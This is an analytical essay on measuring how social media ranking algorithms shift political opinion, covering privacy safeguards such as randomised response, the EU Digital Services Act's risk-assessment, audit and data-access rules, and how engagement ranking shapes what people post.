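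The choice of question matters as much as the number of answers. Asking users how warmly they feel towards the parties, for example, would have missed the shift in policy opinions among people who switched X's algorithm on. Asking about several policies would cover more, but it would create a more detailed record of people's politics.

### Privacy and manipulation

Many users would reasonably object to a platform recording their political opinions. European data protection law specially protects this information, and a list of people's answers would be valuable to hackers, campaigns and repressive governments. Platforms can already guess many users' politics from their likes, but a series of direct answers linked to an account would be more accurate and harder for the user to deny.

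Manipulation worries me more, because the system that predicts whether a video is worth someone's time could also be trained to predict whether it will make them feel warmer towards a political party. The platform could then rank videos partly by that prediction. Even if it only wanted to reduce hostility between parties, a company would be adjusting people's political attitudes, and a less scrupulous owner could use the same data to help a candidate.

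Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to study whether emotions spread, according to *Outer Limits* (2026). It did not tell those users, and an analyst quoted in The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014) said it should have.

But a platform can change users' opinions whether or not it measures them. X's algorithm, for example, shifted users' policy views in 2023. Refusing to ask about politics protects users from one misuse of their answers, but it leaves the public with no evidence of how the feed affects opinions. It seems better to measure opinion and keep the answers away from the people who design the ranking.

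Earlier studies have surveyed users while protecting their privacy. In Meta's 2020 election experiments, participants consented to the surveys, and the academics received platform-wide data only in aggregate, according to the University of Texas at Austin. Columbia Business School's *Better Social Media Study*, which uses a browser extension and surveys people's attitudes, has approval from a university ethics board, encrypts its database and never collects private messages. Requiring consent can bias the results, since volunteers may react differently from other users.

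A stronger safeguard would be to have an independent body run the survey. The platform would tell it only which ranking each participant received, and the body would return group averages. This requires access that companies seldom give. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out that platforms routinely run experiments but rarely make them available to academics. Publishing the ranking weights, as Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes, would help outsiders check that the score doesn't use predictions about political opinion.

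Platforms could also avoid learning anyone's true answer. In a method called randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, chance decides whether a person's real answer counts. In one version, the user's phone flips a virtual coin before sending the answer to a yes-or-no question. On heads it sends the real answer, and on tails it sends "yes" or "no" at random. Anyone who sees a "yes" cannot be sure that the person meant it, but the platform can still estimate the average, because

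share of "yes" received = 0.25 + 0.5 × true share of "yes"

The random answers halve any difference between two groups, so the platform needs about four times as many people. To detect an effect of 0.027 SD on a question that splits users evenly, it needs about 86,000 people per group. Adjusting for users' earlier answers would reduce this number very little, because the phone randomises those too. The total of 172,000 is less than 2% of the users in Meta's Reels test. Randomised response protects individuals but does not prevent manipulation, because a platform could still use the group averages to learn which ranking moves opinion in the direction it wants.

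## How European law asks platforms to assess effects on public debate

Large platforms could measure changes in opinion, since they already survey their users about posts and ads. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) comes closest of any law to requiring them to do so. It obliges the largest platforms to assess harm from their recommendation systems, including harm to public debate, but lets them decide how to measure that harm.

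### Four duties and no prescribed measure

The strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, these companies must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks from the design or use of their services, including their algorithms. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as well as illegal content, threats to fundamental rights, and harm to health or minors.

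Article 35 requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, such as testing and adapting their recommender systems. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Article 40 gives approved outside researchers access to platform data.

None of these articles requires a company to find out what its users think about politics. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, mentions surveys and focus groups, but as ways to consult people about the assessment. Yet the European Commission, the EU's executive, assumes that platforms affect opinion. Its *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), which cover elections, describe platforms as important venues for "shaping public opinion and voter behaviour".

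An assessment could reasonably leave out changes of opinion, because they are not harms in themselves and a regulator that treated a shift to the left or right as damage would be taking sides. Greater hostility between parties is easier to call a negative effect, but some of that anger may be justified. Still, a company could report how its ranking changes opinions without deciding which changes are bad, and regulators could then judge those effects.

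### What Google, TikTok and Meta count

Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) covers the year to June 2025. Google wrote 42 "risk statements" and estimated how severe and how likely each harm would be without safeguards. It then judged how well its safeguards deal with each risk and how much risk remains.

Three of the 42 statements come under civic discourse. They cover the risks that a service carries deceptive information about elections or unrest, that digital threats target users around elections, and that a service removes content needed as legal evidence. None of the three covers how recommendations affect viewers' opinions or their feelings about political opponents.

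Google's main measure of success on YouTube is the violative view rate:

violative view rate = views of videos that break YouTube's rules ÷ all views

Reviewers check a sample of videos to estimate the share of YouTube views that go to rule-breaking videos, which is about 0.1%. In the first quarter of 2025, YouTube removed 54.67% of rule-breaking videos before anyone had watched them and another 27.28% after one to ten views. Google prefers this share to a count of removals, because a count treats a video removed after 100 views the same as one removed after a million.

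That is a good reason, and the view rate is a better measure of exposure than most, but it only covers exposure to videos that break the rules. YouTube would allow most one-sided videos like those in the Tsinghua experiment, and most of the conservative posts that X's algorithm favoured in 2023. If YouTube changed its ranking so that 90% of a viewer's political videos came from one side instead of 50%, the rate could stay at 0.1%.

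The rate also depends on the rules. Google notes that it may rise for a while after a policy update, when reviewers begin to count videos that used to be acceptable. YouTube could also lower the rate by dropping a rule, even if people kept watching the same videos.

Google mentions polarisation and, to counter it, offers a page that gathers different kinds of coverage of a news story. It doesn't report how many people use the page or whether it affects them. Google also concedes that an elevated risk to civic discourse remains on YouTube, which it attributes largely to "external factors", including the viral nature of misleading political information. This factor is not entirely external, because how far a video spreads on YouTube depends partly on YouTube's own recommendations.

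TikTok devoted eight pages of an earlier risk assessment to elections and civic discourse, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Those pages focused on election misinformation and did not mention the manipulation of TikTok's recommender system, which the Commission was investigating.

TikTok and Meta publish more figures under a code of conduct on disinformation, which became part of the Act's framework in July 2025. TikTok says that in the second half of 2025 it proactively removed more than 98% of the videos that broke its integrity and authenticity rules, but that percentage can only include violations TikTok knows about. Meta (2026) reports acting against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. The 59% rise could mean that people created more fake accounts or that Meta caught more of them. Meta's estimate of how common fake accounts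 are is more useful, and it rose from about 4% to 5% of daily users. Neither figure shows whether the accounts influenced anyone.

Companies must also send their moderation decisions to a public database, where one category is called "Negative effects on civic discourse or elections". The DSA Transparency Database's *Statement of reason details* gives an example from that category, a video posted on 8 May 2026 that an automated system had flagged for breaking rules on misinformation. The category's name closely follows the wording of Article 34, but a decision filed there records how a company classified a post and is not evidence that the post affected public debate.

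Companies had not yet published all their 2026 assessments by the start of December. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, explain that child safety was the dominant subject in those available, and that companies had begun to consider generative AI when assessing most harms. TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but Scott and Jahangir note that it is unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform.

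The published assessments probably understate what companies can measure. Litigation documents show that Snap and YouTube have used both behavioural records and users' own reports to study late-night use, lost sleep and regret, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found very little of this in the two companies' EU assessments. The studies concern well-being rather than politics, but they show that a company can combine both kinds of evidence to study an effect on its users.

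### What auditors and regulators have said

Google (2025), in its response to that year's audit, reports that it complied with 94% of the audited obligations in all material respects. Each service still received an overall opinion of "negative", because EU rules require that verdict if a company fails on even one obligation. Google objects that a failure may concern only how it documents its compliance. Neither the percentage nor the verdict shows how YouTube affects public debate, because both cover many obligations and assessing that effect is only one of them.

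Meta's first audit was even less informative. The auditor declined to assess most of the company's compliance with Articles 34 and 35 because the Commission was already investigating Meta over systemic risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*.

Auditors can challenge a company's reasoning when they have a clear standard to apply. In its 2026 assessment, Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The Commission had published detailed guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, but Articles 34 and 35 contain no comparable standard for deciding whether a company has properly measured its effect on opinion.

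National regulators and the Commission publish a joint report on systemic risks each year. In the first, published in November 2025, they listed algorithmic amplification among the risks to civic discourse, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. They also judged the platforms' countermeasures effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*. If that judgment relies on the companies' own figures, it is hard to accept for effects on opinion, because those figures mostly measure how much content the companies removed and how quickly. Watolla's *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the report as largely a descriptive compilation.

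Civil society groups have been more critical of the platforms. *From First to Second Iteration*, by Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), compares the first two rounds of assessments, partly on whether outsiders could measure how well the countermeasures work. EPD says the two groups found "no meaningful evolution" in how companies describe threats to civic discourse. Companies still mostly blamed outside actors rather than their own design. A company that sees the danger as foreign propaganda will count fake accounts but has little reason to test its ranking.

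### What researchers can learn from platform data

Under Article 40, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data. The European Commission says such research can examine systemic risks in the EU or the impact of measures against them. A separate rule covers public data, such as open posts.

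Researchers' access to platform data has come slowly. In October 2025 the Commission accused Meta and TikTok of making that data hard to obtain, according to Lincoln Daily News' *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules*.

With good access to a platform's logs, researchers could see which posts a person was shown, in what order, and what the person did next. The logs would be far more reliable than people's memories, but they don't contain opinions. Even if researchers added a survey, they would need to assign people to different rankings at random to separate the effect of a ranking from the views people already held.

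Platforms already assign users at random when they test new rankings. The Commission's detailed rules on data access, in force since October 2025, give the results of such tests as an example of what researchers may request. But those results will include users' opinions only if the platform asked for them. Article 40 provides access to existing data and doesn't entitle researchers to order a new survey or experiment. A platform can object to a request for data it doesn't have.

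Researchers could instead survey their own volunteers and, with their consent, ask the platform which ranking each one had received. The difficulty is that a test often covers only a small share of users. The smallest effect, in SD, that a study can reliably detect is about

2.8 × √(1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the two groups. Suppose 50,000 volunteers answer the survey, but the platform is testing the new ranking on 1% of its users. Only about 500 of the volunteers will have it, and the study can detect an effect of 0.13 SD at best. That is nearly five times the fall in polarization found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. If the platform helped the researchers to recruit 25,000 people from each group, the same number of answers could reveal an effect of 0.025 SD.

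So platforms would help most by inviting a random sample of users in both groups to take a survey. Researchers can also assign rankings themselves with a browser extension, as several teams have done without the platforms' consent, but this doesn't cover what people see on their phones.

### Ranking also changes what people post

Even a well-run experiment on readers would miss part of a ranking's effect on public debate, because people who post learn from the ranking what spreads. In the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review in November 2026, Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" and uses this idea to explain how the risk to public debate can remain serious even when experiments disagree about short-term persuasion.

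A simple model shows how much an experiment could miss. Suppose 10% of posts are angry, the ranking gives an angry post 1.2 times as many views as any other, and people copy what succeeds, so that each month's posts have the same mix as the previous month's views. If s is the share of angry posts one month, the share in the next is

1.2s ÷ (1.2s + 1 − s)

The share of angry posts rises to 11.8% after one month and to 41% after ten. Researchers who then assign people at random to a chronological or an engagement-ranked feed will find 41% angry posts in the chronological feed and 45% in the engagement-ranked one. Their experiment can measure the effect of that gap of about four points, but not the effect of the 31-point rise, because both groups experience the rise.

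Real people copy successful posts less closely than this, and many post for friends without caring about reach. Clementson's article is a commentary, so it offers an argument but no new measurement of the effect.

EFCSN, a network of European fact-checkers, reports that one of its members found 550 TikTok accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI-generated videos of protests that never happened. Their aim was to attract engagement and qualify for TikTok's payments to creators. Another member found that accounts with low credibility received about eight times as many interactions as credible ones on YouTube, and about seven times as many on Facebook. These figures show an incentive to post such material, but they don't show how much of that incentive comes from the feed's ranking. TikTok's payments also encourage it, and sensational falsehoods might attract more interactions even in a chronological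 feed.

Surveys of individual readers are poorly suited to finding this effect. A survey repeated over several years would include it, but mixed with the effects of everything else that had happened in politics. Behavioural data is much more useful here, because the outcome is what people post. Likes and views are weak proxies for a reader's opinion, but here they matter as the rewards that posters respond to, so researchers don't have to assume that they stand for anything else.

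With access to posts and their reach, researchers could check whether the accounts that gained most from angry posts went on to write more of them. A known change in the ranking would allow a better test. Newspapers, for example, write separate headlines for print and for the web, and only the web headlines appear in feeds. If the web headlines became calmer after a platform stopped boosting angry posts, while the print ones stayed the same, the ranking would be a likely cause. A platform could also remove the extra reach of angry posts for a random half of its creators, then compare what the two halves post over the following months. This comparison would probably underestimate the effect, because creators copy each other.

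None of these tests would show that readers had changed their minds. But Article 34 refers to negative effects on civic discourse, and a feed that gradually makes public debate angrier may have such an effect even if no reader's opinion changes. Platforms could begin to assess that part of the risk with records they already hold.
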